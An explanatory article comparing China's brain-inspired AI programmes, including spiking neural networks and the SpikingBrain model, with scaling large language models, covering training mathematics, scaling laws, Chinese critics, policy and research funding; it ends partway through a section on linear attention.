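# Brain-inspired AI as a Chinese route to artificial general intelligence, compared with scaling large language models

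## What brain-inspired AI means and how it differs from a language model

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence (BI-AI, in Chinese 类脑智能) is AI designed to copy features of the brain or of human cognition. Several state-backed Chinese institutes treat it as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. China's 2017 national AI plan presents it as a path toward AGI, according to *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Systems from this work include language models that compute with nerve-like pulses, chips for this kind of computation, simulated nervous systems, and an agent that learns by acting in a simulated environment.

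The main alternative to brain-inspired AI, in China as elsewhere, is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. An LLM is a large neural network that developers first train to predict text and then tune further. Much of the progress in LLMs has come from scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), data and computing power. Some Chinese scientists who lead brain-inspired projects doubt that scaling alone will ever produce general intelligence.

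### Three levels of inspiration

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, another CSET report, sort uses of the term "brain-inspired AI" (BI-AI) into three levels. In the loosest sense, all AI is brain-inspired, because our idea of intelligence comes from biological brains, as do the neurons and connections in neural networks. Weak BI-AI imitates cognitive skills, such as intuitive reasoning or telling an object from its background, whether or not it uses the same methods as the brain. Strong BI-AI tries to describe accurately in mathematics what the brain does and to run those descriptions on a computer. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, renamed the levels inspiration by default, de facto inspiration and inspiration by design.

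"Strong" in this sense is unrelated to "strong AI", an older name for human-level AI. A faithful simulation of a worm's nervous system would be strong BI-AI but have hardly any intelligence, while a language model could match people at most tasks without copying any biology. Hannas and colleagues note in a footnote that some researchers believe AGI requires strong BI-AI, but that is a hypothesis about how to reach AGI, not part of the definition of strong BI-AI.

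The level of brain inspiration determines what a result can prove. Suppose a laboratory reports that its brain-inspired model matches an ordinary one. If the model is brain-inspired only by default, the label adds no information, because it applies equally to the ordinary model. If the model is weak BI-AI, the result supports a particular engineering idea, which someone with no interest in brains might also have had. Only strong BI-AI can produce evidence that copying biology helps, and only if the copied part is responsible for the model's performance.

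Both brain-inspired models and other language models can use a mixture-of-experts design, so its presence does not distinguish them. In this design, a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese Academy of Sciences project, compares this to the specialised regions of biological networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese language model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, describe the same design as plain engineering.

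The features that Hannas and colleagues list for strong BI-AI include a brain-like structure and function, information encoded as pulses over time, capacity for trillions of connections, low computing requirements, and learning from a single pass over the data. They call these features aspirational. They also quote an estimate that only 5 to 10% of a real neuron's input comes from the preceding layer, compared with nearly all of it in an artificial network. Most actual systems copy one or two features and are otherwise conventional, so it makes more sense to assess the level of each component than the level of the whole system.

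### What "AGI" means in Chinese

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), literally "general" followed by "artificial intelligence". Translators can render it as "artificial general intelligence", which suggests something like a human mind, or as "general-purpose AI", which suggests software with many uses. Hannas and colleagues prefer "general AI". They argue that the Chinese word order attaches "general" to "artificial intelligence" as a unit, so the phrase doesn't imply a human model. They found that hundreds of Chinese documents use it to describe the pursuit of more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above the human level. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence uses the same order in its English name. The translator of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an article about the institute's director, also prefers "general purpose AI", but CSET published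 the translation and the translator's note cites CSET's own earlier argument, so this adds little independent support.

The word order of 通用人工智能 probably should not carry much weight in brain-inspired research. In a 2016 review, which Hannas and colleagues translate in part, Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu write that the field's goal is to "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, define the Chinese term as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, which is close to the usual English sense of AGI. In a Chinese announcement, the term may refer to a versatile product or a human-level machine, and readers can only tell which from the context.

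### How a language model learns from text

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and training adjusts them.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every position in a text it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

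Loss = −[log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + log p(t₄ | t₁, t₂, t₃) + …]

Here p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) is the probability the model gives to the third token after reading the first two. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains the formula with the words "The quick brown fox jumps". The probabilities used here are invented, and each word counts as one token. Suppose the model, given "The", assigns 0.01 to "quick", then 0.5 to "brown", 0.8 to "fox" and 0.4 to "jumps". The negative logarithms are 4.61, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.92, which add up to 6.44, or 1.61 per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over five candidates each time would get the same score. If training raises "jumps" from 0.4 to 0.6, the total falls by 0.41. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary of the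 larger *K2-Horizon* models would score about 12.4 per token.

No one has to label the training text, because it already contains the answers. This allows very large training sets, typically between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens according to *Large Language Models* (2025), an introduction for physicists.

Backpropagation works out how each of the billions of weights should change. The network first runs forwards to produce its probabilities, and the loss is calculated from them. The algorithm then goes back through the layers from the output, using the chain rule to find each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. This gradient is the product of the error that reaches the unit, the slope of the unit's output function, and the input that arrived through the weight (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019, *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*).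 Each weight then moves a small step against its gradient. With a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.002.

The slope in that product matters for spiking networks. Backpropagation also has to send errors back through the whole network and keep every unit's activity in memory until the errors reach it. Neftci and colleagues think these requirements may not suit the constraints of a brain or a brain-like chip, and some Chinese neuroscientists would like to replace the algorithm with learning rules from biology.

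Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for every token so far, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' "values", so when it processes a pronoun, it can use information from a noun hundreds of words earlier.

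The comparisons take a lot of computation because their number grows with the square of the text's length. The store of keys and values also grows in proportion to the length. Pan and colleagues propose linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, as part of a brain-inspired remedy. Developers of conventional models are also trying to reduce these demands. DeepSeek compresses the stored keys and values, and at a length of one million tokens the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of the memory for keys and values.

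### Scaling laws

The case for making language models bigger rests on a regularity in the loss. In its basic form,

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, L∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, puts it in everyday terms: doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many. (Both figures correspond to an α of roughly 0.075 with the floor left out. With a floor, halving the loss may be impossible.) The data should grow along with the parameters, or the additional parameters learn little.

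*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling curve as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one range to another. Within the ranges that developers have tried, the curve has been a good guide. Four *K2-Horizon* models, which span almost a tenfold range in size and were each trained on 22 trillion tokens, followed nearly identical loss curves once the developers put them on a common scale. In its June keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI said that "the scaling laws are holding". The company has a large stake in this being true, but the claim fits the other evidence.

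The scaling law predicts a model's loss on text. It does not predict which abilities appear at a given loss, or whether general intelligence is among them. Someone can therefore accept every published scaling curve and still think, as several of the Chinese critics do, that scaling will not lead to general intelligence.

### After the first stage

A model that has only learned to predict text is not very useful. Hanada observes that, when given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further, and by 2026 this training had become elaborate.

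The largest *K2-Horizon* model, for example, first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Its developers continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including records of AI agents at work. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train separate copies in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The developers merged the copies into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar process, with training on 32 to 33 trillion tokens of text, then reinforcement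 learning of specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and finally a single model that learns from all the specialists.

Mathematically the step from prediction to reward is smaller than it sounds. In the simplest version, which Hanada derives, the model writes a response y to a prompt x and receives a reward R. The weights then move in the direction

R · ∇ log p(y | x)

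which is the gradient that would make the response more probable, multiplied by the reward. Next-token training uses the same gradient with human text in place of the model's own response and without the factor R. A correct solution with reward 1 becomes more likely, and a failed one with reward 0 leaves the weights alone.

"Next-token prediction" describes how a current language model gets most of its knowledge, but it describes the finished model poorly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that developers evaluated the flagship models of mid-2026 mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The description is still partly accurate, because the first stage of training takes most of the computing power in *K2-Horizon*, training on demonstrations uses the same loss, and the model still produces one token at a time. But part of the learning signal now comes from the consequences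 of the model's own actions. Advocates of embodiment (learning by acting through a body in a real or simulated environment) criticize language models partly for lacking such a signal. The environments in which the models act are mostly software, and it is debatable how much of the physical world they can stand in for.

### The spiking neuron

The units of an ordinary neural network output a number every time the network runs. Biological neurons are silent most of the time and communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The units of a spiking neural network imitate this by accumulating input until it reaches a threshold and then sending a spike.

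The most common model of such a unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that the nerve behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor, which fills with charge and slowly leaks it. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, give the rule for one time step as

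U[t] = β · U[t−1] + W · X[t] − θ · S[t−1]

U is the neuron's potential, its running total. β is the fraction of U kept from one step to the next, W · X is the weighted input, and θ is the threshold. S is 1 if the potential has crossed the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the last term subtracts θ after each spike.

With β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a constant weighted input of 0.4, the potential rises from zero to 0.4 in the first step. It reaches 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 in the second step and 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 = 1.084 in the third. This exceeds θ, so the neuron fires. Subtracting θ brings the next value down to 0.376. The potential then rises to 0.738 and 1.064, and the neuron fires again. This repeats, with a spike every third step. If the input doubles to 0.8, the neuron settles into firing in two steps out of three. If the input is only 0.05, the potential levels off at 0.5 and the neuron never fires.

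The neuron thus converts the strength of its input into a rate of pulses and keeps a short memory of earlier input. A silent neuron passes nothing on, and a pulse has the value 1, so the receiving unit can add the stored weight without multiplying. Neuromorphic chips, which compute only when pulses arrive, can use both properties to save energy.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, which describes the flow of ions through the cell membrane, reproduces real firing patterns much better than the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan and colleagues consider the Hodgkin–Huxley model far too slow for large models, and they simplify even the leaky neuron by removing the leak. Hannas and colleagues consider the integrate-and-fire model inadequate for strong BI-AI because it omits, among other things, brain-wide oscillations and chemical signals that affect whole regions. Neftci and colleagues show that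 a spiking network is a special case of the recurrent neural network, a standard type whose state carries over from one step to the next, so spikes alone do not put a system outside conventional deep learning.

Spikes make the network hard to train because each one is all or nothing. If a slightly larger weight lifts the neuron in the example from 0.76 to 0.77, its output is still 0. The loss does not change, so the gradient does not show that the weight was moving in a useful direction. One factor in the product above is the slope of the output function, which is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A zero factor makes the whole product zero, so no error signal reaches the weights behind the neuron.

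The usual workaround is the surrogate gradient. The network fires real all-or-nothing spikes on the forward pass, and on the backward pass the algorithm replaces the slope of the step with that of a smooth curve. A neuron at 0.76 then counts as "nearly firing", and its weights receive a correction. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses this method. The method works, but the network's brain-like units still learn through backpropagation, with an approximate slope in place of the real one. Other researchers convert a conventionally trained network into a spiking one, or use local rules in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Only local rules bring the learning itself closer to biology.

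### The two approaches side by side

BI-AI researchers want their systems to keep learning after training, as brains learn throughout life. A language model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed once people start using it. The model can take in new information from the text it is given, but Hannas and colleagues list the difficulty of adding knowledge beyond that text without retraining as a known weakness of LLMs. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Online learning, meaning learning during use, is a goal for language models too, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists it as a future direction.

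The right-hand column below mixes working practice with ambition, and the word "aim" marks the ambitions.

| | Large language model | Brain-inspired AI, mainly spiking networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of computation | A unit that outputs a number on every run, with attention linking the tokens | A neuron that builds up a potential and sends a pulse at a threshold |
| Learning signal | Next-token error, then rewards for successful actions, both through backpropagation | Surrogate gradients, conversion from a trained network, or local rules from biology |
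| Data | Tens of trillions of tokens in the largest recent models, plus practice in software environments | Varies by system; the aim is to learn from few examples, ideally in one pass |
| Memory | Weights, plus stored keys and values for the current text | Strengths of connections, plus potentials that fade within a few steps |
| Hardware | Graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips | GPUs in many projects, including SpikingBrain; neuromorphic chips in others |
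| Learning during use | Normally none in the weights; new information stays in the current text | Possible with local rules; the aim is lifelong learning without forgetting |

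## Who in China argues for another route, and how much support it has

The Chinese case for another route starts from a comparison with the brain, which weighs about three pounds and runs on roughly 25 watts. In their 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues credit the brain with many high-level abilities that artificial networks lacked. Chinese scientists have since used the comparison to identify specific faults in language models. In April 2024, Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University in Shanghai, said that the models consume too much data and computing power, are prone to catastrophic forgetting, reason weakly, and do not detect their own errors or identify the causes.

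Hannas and colleagues collected his remarks and many similar ones for their 2025 study of Chinese critics. The table combines the critics' complaints with the remedies that they and other researchers in brain-inspired AI propose.

| Bottleneck | Complaint | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and computing cost | Large networks need far more power than a brain | Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips |
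| Appetite for data | Models need trillions of tokens, while people learn from a few examples | Learning from few examples |
| Forgetting | New training erases earlier skills | Rules from biology that control how stable each connection is |
| Weak reasoning | Models match patterns in text and have no separate mechanism for reasoning | A cognitive architecture with specialised parts |
| Hallucination | Models state falsehoods fluently and cannot tell that they are wrong | Links to stores of checked knowledge |
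| No grounding | Models know the physical world only through recorded data | Embodiment |
| No values | Models have no motives of their own | A built-in value system that drives learning |

A language model could need far more energy and text than a person and still become generally intelligent, if someone paid for it, so the complaints about its cost and data needs do not rule it out. The complaints about reasoning, grounding and values are more serious because, if they are correct, adding parameters and text will not help. Forgetting is a fundamental obstacle only if general intelligence requires learning throughout life, as many advocates of brain-inspired AI believe.

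In their own explanation of hallucination, Hannas and colleagues argue that a neural network fills the gaps between its training examples and keeps facts and guesses in the same weights, whereas the brain stores facts separately. They also cite *Large Language Models Are In-context Semantic Reasoners Rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, a 2023 paper co-authored by Zhu Songchun, as evidence that a huge memory for text had hidden how poorly the models reasoned.

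Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu and the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, also objects to tokens, because written Chinese has no spaces between words and it is unclear where one unit should end and the next begin. This seems to be a minor problem, since a token can be a single character. Nearly all of these statements date from 2023 and 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now.

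### Adding to language models or replacing them

The critics disagree about what should happen to language models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, has designed several of them and founded Zhipu, a language-model company that had 800 staff and a valuation of $2.5 billion in May 2024. He thinks the scaling law "still has a long way to go", but that scaling alone does not guarantee general intelligence. He wants models to be embodied in the world, and he thinks studying the brain could inspire better designs, although a large model need not work the way a brain does. His doubts about scaling deserve more attention than most because his company sells language models.

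Huang Tiejun of Peking University founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also builds language models. He describes three paths to general AI:

- "information models", which learn from big data with a great deal of computing power;
- embodied models, which learn through reinforcement learning;
- emulation of the brain.

Huang, too, expects the scaling laws to hold. He calls the abilities of language models "static emergence based on big data", meaning that they arise from a fixed set of data, whereas an embodied system gains new abilities by interacting with its surroundings. He believes that general intelligence will require all three paths. In a 2019 paper, he and two colleagues predicted that spiking networks, part of the brain-like path, would lead within 20 years to machines that perform far better than the brain.

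Xu Bo, the director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming set out a more detailed programme in 2023. They argue that language models grow by adding neurons, layers and connections of the same kind, while the brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules. They think interaction with an environment would help language models toward general intelligence, and that backpropagation could be "improved or even replaced" by learning rules from biology. One such rule changes a connection according to the timing of spikes, and another lets chemical signals alter how easily connections change.

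Zhang Yaqin also wants to add parts, but he proposes physical principles and knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the relations between them), which draw little on how the brain works.

Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) on the premise that language models are a dead end, and he says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. He compares China's progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. His alternative is a cognitive architecture driven by values, which makes it weak brain-inspired AI (BI-AI).

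Zeng Yi, who leads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the CAS Institute of Automation, is building a platform based on spiking networks and is much closer to strong BI-AI. He has said that researchers can create AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and mechanisms, and the laws of evolution. Hannas and colleagues quote this from an October 2022 article, published the month before ChatGPT came out, so he was not responding to the models that people now argue about. His claim is also about what kind of AI is worth having, and does not predict that language models will stall.

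Others are also pessimistic about scaling but do not offer a system of their own. Li Wu, who directs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, said in 2024 that merely expanding models from billions to hundreds of billions of parameters would not achieve true intelligence. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, agreed with the American critic Gary Marcus that ChatGPT's technical route would not lead to true intelligence.

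Different evidence would support each camp. If a language model with a robot body or a better memory reached general intelligence, Tang and Huang would have been right and Zhu wrong. Reinforcement learning in software environments already gives language models part of what the moderates asked for. Most of the critics also have an interest in the outcome, because they run institutes whose funding depends on the belief that scaling alone is not enough.

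### Brain-inspired AI in Chinese policy

Brain research entered Chinese science policy before AI did. The national science plan for 2006 to 2020 made brain science and cognition a main topic of basic research, whereas AI first appeared in a ministry-level notice in 2015. In March 2016 the government approved the China Brain Project, a 15-year programme that planners describe as "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces cognition, and one wing is the treatment of brain disease. The other wing is brain-inspired computing and AI, together with brain-computer interfaces, a separate field that connects brains to machines. A national science and technology plan published that July included brain science and brain-inspired research among its major projects, but not AI as such.

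The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, count 27 uses of the word "brain" in the plan and about 20 of "brain-inspired". They classify two of its eight areas of basic theory as brain-inspired AI. One covers brain-like perception, learning, memory and control, but the other, hybrid intelligence, is largely about people and machines working together, so brain-inspired AI proper accounts for about one area in eight. The proportion was similar at the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants to individual scholars, which made AI a funding category in January 2018 and devoted one of its seven divisions to AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience.

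After ChatGPT, language models became the top priority. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI. Items 7 to 10 cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and software and hardware for large models. Item 11 calls for "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. It supports research into how neurons connect and encode information, which could lead to new network designs and training methods.

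In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, said that China must explore the development of general AI "in multiple ways". Hannas and colleagues report that his examples were embodied intelligence, distributed group intelligence, human-machine hybrids, enhanced intelligence and autonomous decision-making. Brain-inspired AI was not among them. A month later Beijing's Haidian district published a three-year plan for embodied AI that included humanoid robots that replicate some brain functions. By then, "another path" in official language seems to have meant embodied AI at least as often as brain-inspired AI.

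Hannas and colleagues suspect a political motive too. Large statistical models are hard to censor because nobody fully understands how they work, and a system with built-in values might suit the Communist Party better. They infer this partly from Zhu's argument that AI needs to share people's values before people can trust it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, includes the brain-inspired route among its research aims. It lists eight frontier fields of science and technology, with AI separate from brain science and brain-inspired research. The AI entry includes tasks such as better chips and more interpretable algorithms. The brain science entry mostly concerns brain function and disease, but it ends with the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It gives no budget, deadline or design for that system.

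The rest of the plan puts far more weight on using AI throughout the economy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that the plan promotes agents, embodied intelligence and multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), but only proposes to "explore" AGI.

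According to Ben Murphy of CSET, the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects. This change may matter more to the brain-inspired institutes. The largest AI companies concentrate on language models, so it could move public money toward those models.

CAS, which runs the institutes of Xu, Poo and Zeng, announced its own plan for the period in September 2026. Inside BCI (2026), a trade publication, lists the plan's six named priority fields, which include AI and brain-computer interfaces but not brain-inspired AI. The list is open-ended, and CAS could support brain-inspired work under AI, so the omission is only weak evidence of lower priority.

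### What the published research shows

Plans and speeches are easy to produce, so CSET also examined what Chinese scientists publish. For a 2023 study, it collected 850 papers by researchers with Chinese affiliations, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. The team searched in Chinese and English for a dozen topics, including memory, reasoning, embodiment, neuromorphic hardware and generative models. An expert assessed the results, and the team looked for more work by the researchers who wrote the most interesting papers, then narrowed the collection in several rounds. Peking University appears on 153 papers, the CAS Institute of Automation on 152 and Tsinghua on 139. CSET concludes that China's stated pursuit of general AI is genuine.

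The study also attributes 70% of the papers to five Beijing institutions, which is probably too high. The team got the 587 papers behind this figure by adding up the five institutions' separate totals, and it recorded up to two affiliations per author. A paper from two of the institutions therefore counts twice. This must happen often with the CAS Institute of Automation and the CAS university, since researchers such as Xu Bo hold posts at both.

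A hand-picked collection of papers can establish that a line of research exists and who is doing it, but not how common it is. The team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, and made no comparable count of work on language models. CSET acknowledges that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general and that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert's choices. The collection also includes many papers on weak BI-AI.

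In a 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues asked whether the faults of language models were driving Chinese researchers to look for alternatives. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards that combined terms for general AI and language models. They found 78 and rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 that address problems that keep large models from reaching general intelligence.

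The list of 24 papers is limited evidence of a brain-inspired movement. Judging by the titles, only three present brain-inspired methods, two from Zeng's group and one from Xu's. Zhu is an author of six. Several others are ordinary language-model research, such as work on more efficient fine-tuning. Tang Jie co-wrote one, about controlling a model's output, with Yang Zhilin, who later founded the language-model company Moonshot AI. The papers show that Chinese researchers take the faults of language models seriously, but many of these researchers are trying to fix the models. The search was also built around those faults, so it was bound to find people working on them.

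Neither study measured how close anyone was to general intelligence. In 2020, Hannas and colleagues found no indication that a breakthrough was imminent. They also sent a survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers. Of the 49 who answered, 74% expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI someday (83% of specialists in the field and 64% of other AI and neuroscience researchers). Most of those who predicted AGI thought it was more than ten years away. The survey is a poor guide to wider Chinese opinion because only 5.8% of those contacted responded, and half of the respondents were specialists in brain-inspired AI.

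### How much of China's effort goes to it

Nobody has a reliable total for Chinese spending on brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not calculate even the science foundation's share, because the foundation published the necessary breakdown only for its smaller types of grant and some projects filed under neuroscience-inspired AI turned out to be conventional. Ministries, cities and companies also fund this research.

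Budgets for individual projects are easier to find, and some are large:

- CAS budgeted 600 million yuan ($84 million) over ten years for a programme to map brain functions, which it later extended to brain-inspired AI.
- The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing expected to cost 400 million yuan ($56 million) a year at full capacity.
- An institute in Suzhou had 450 million yuan ($63 million) for five years and a staff of 120.
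- Poo's centre in Shanghai opened a "brain intelligence" park in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion, and by 2020 it had the promise of another $2.85 billion.

Much of this money pays for neuroscience. The Suzhou institute maps the brains of mammals. Hannas and Chang describe the Shanghai budget as money for brain-inspired AI, but the park also works with cloned monkeys, which suggests that a good deal of its work is biology. The American neuroscientist Christof Koch said in 2020 that the CAS mapping programme had "netted only modest new scientific insights".

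The most quoted estimate comes from William Hannas, who told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40% of Chinese government spending on AGI might go to alternative paths. He based this on the number of funding items in government documents for 2024 and 2025, and said that no one knows the exact figures. Counting items gives a small grant the same weight as a large one. The estimate also leaves out what private companies spend on their own models.

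Those companies have made language models the most visible part of Chinese AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models and Huawei with Pangu all develop them, and in 2024 more than 90 companies in Haidian district alone were building large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open model in the world, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times* that mentions the model before any other achievement. Chen and Gu also report that China has more than 600 million generative AI users, and that six of the world's ten largest applicants for generative AI patents are based there.

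Many Chinese developers see language models themselves as a route to general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues (2025) list Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and Moonshot among the organisations that build them with general AI as a declared goal. Tang Jie, who is confident in further scaling, is one of these developers. The size of Kimi K3 suggests that his competitors at Moonshot are also confident enough in scaling to pay for a model that large.

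American export controls on advanced chips are one reason Chinese researchers consider other routes, according to the Washington Times. A brain-inspired system that needed less computation would need fewer chips, but a chip shortage is also a reason to make ordinary language models cheaper to run. The government has responded with measures that don't depend on brain-like designs. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds that the controls have pushed the government to get more out of the hardware it already has, through shared computing networks and public cloud services.

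Some Chinese scholars doubt that the country should concentrate on fundamental breakthroughs. In a 2025 essay, translated by Sinification as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen argues that China is relatively weak at going "from 0 to 1" (original invention) and strong at going "from 1 to 10" (improvement and commercial use). He wants the state to create demand for AI applications rather than put a disproportionate amount into basic research. Brain-based general intelligence would be a very ambitious attempt to go from 0 to 1. Brain-inspired researchers have worried about the same weakness. In the 2020 survey, 92% named inadequate basic research as an obstacle to China's next generation of AI, while only 16% named inadequate funding.

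The term "Chinese route" therefore fairly describes a minority programme with unusual official support, but not what most of the Chinese AI industry is doing.

### Critics and similar work abroad

Researchers outside China also make these criticisms. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and drawn resources away from other ideas. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said such models would not reach human intelligence. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, has a similar view to Tang and Huang. He thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence on their own but are promising components of a larger system.

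Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, defends language models by comparing them to the brain. He thinks that they already reason when they predict the next symbol, and that "prediction is a pretty plausible theory of how the brain is learning". If he is right, a language model resembles the brain in the respect that matters most, even though its developers did not try to copy it.

Researchers outside China also build on neuroscience. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine in Texas said his goal was to use the principles of circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to build the next generation of artificial networks. Hannas and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program from Google DeepMind in London that beat human champions at Go, as an earlier success for ideas from the brain. It combined deep learning, which they trace to how brains process sensory information in layers,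 with reinforcement learning, which they trace to how brains learn from rewards.

China's brain-inspired researchers belong to the same international community. In the 2020 survey, 96% of the specialists had studied or worked abroad. Zhu Songchun ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years until 2020.

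## SpikingBrain: turning a language model into a spiking one

SpikingBrain 1.0 is a pair of language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, that the CAS Institute of Automation released in September 2025. The team presents them as an alternative to scaling. In Chen Zishuai's *Global Times* interview *首款类脑脉冲大模型“瞬悉1.0”团队科学家接受《环球时报》专访* (2025), project leader Li Guoqi says that adding parameters, data and computing power has hit a bottleneck. He calls the brain the only general intelligence known so far, and he hopes to build general models from neurons with rich internal workings. In Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025), Xu Bo, who supervised the project with Li, says that SpikingBrain "opens up a non-Transformer technical path" for AI.

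The team built SpikingBrain from Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional transformer from Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch. They replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation, copied parts of it into experts (for the 76B model only), and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. In the last step, the only one that involves spikes, they converted the numbers inside the model into pulses.

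### Cheaper attention

With q, k and v for query, key and value, and s for each token up to the current token t, ordinary attention computes

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ · kₛ) vₛ / Σ exp(qₜ · kₛ)

Each attention operation on a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. For one million tokens, that is about 500 billion, and the network has to store a million keys and values.

Sliding-window attention applies the same formula to only the most recent tokens. SpikingBrain-7B has a window of about 4,000 tokens, which reduces the 500 billion comparisons to about 4 billion.

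Linear attention leaves out the exponential function. Without it, the query can move outside the sum, and the network no longer has to keep the individual keys and values:

oₜ = qₜ Sₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜ

S is the state, a table of fixed size with a row for each number in a key and a column for each number in a value. Each token adds the product of its key and value to the table. The total work now grows in proportion to n instead of n², and the memory stays constant.

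The fixed size also limits how many values the state can keep separate. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. A token with key (1, 0) and value 5, followed by one with key (0, 1) and value 2, gives the state (5, 2). The query (1, 0) correctly retrieves 5. But with two numbers per key, any third key must overlap with at least one of these. If a token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10 comes next, the state becomes (11, 10), and the same query retrieves 11. Full attention can limit the effect of this overlap because the exponential function magnifies the difference between an exact match and a partial one. With the query scaled up to (10, 0), full attention would return 5.09.

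SpikingBrain uses a gated version, in which old entries fade:

Sₜ = gₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜ

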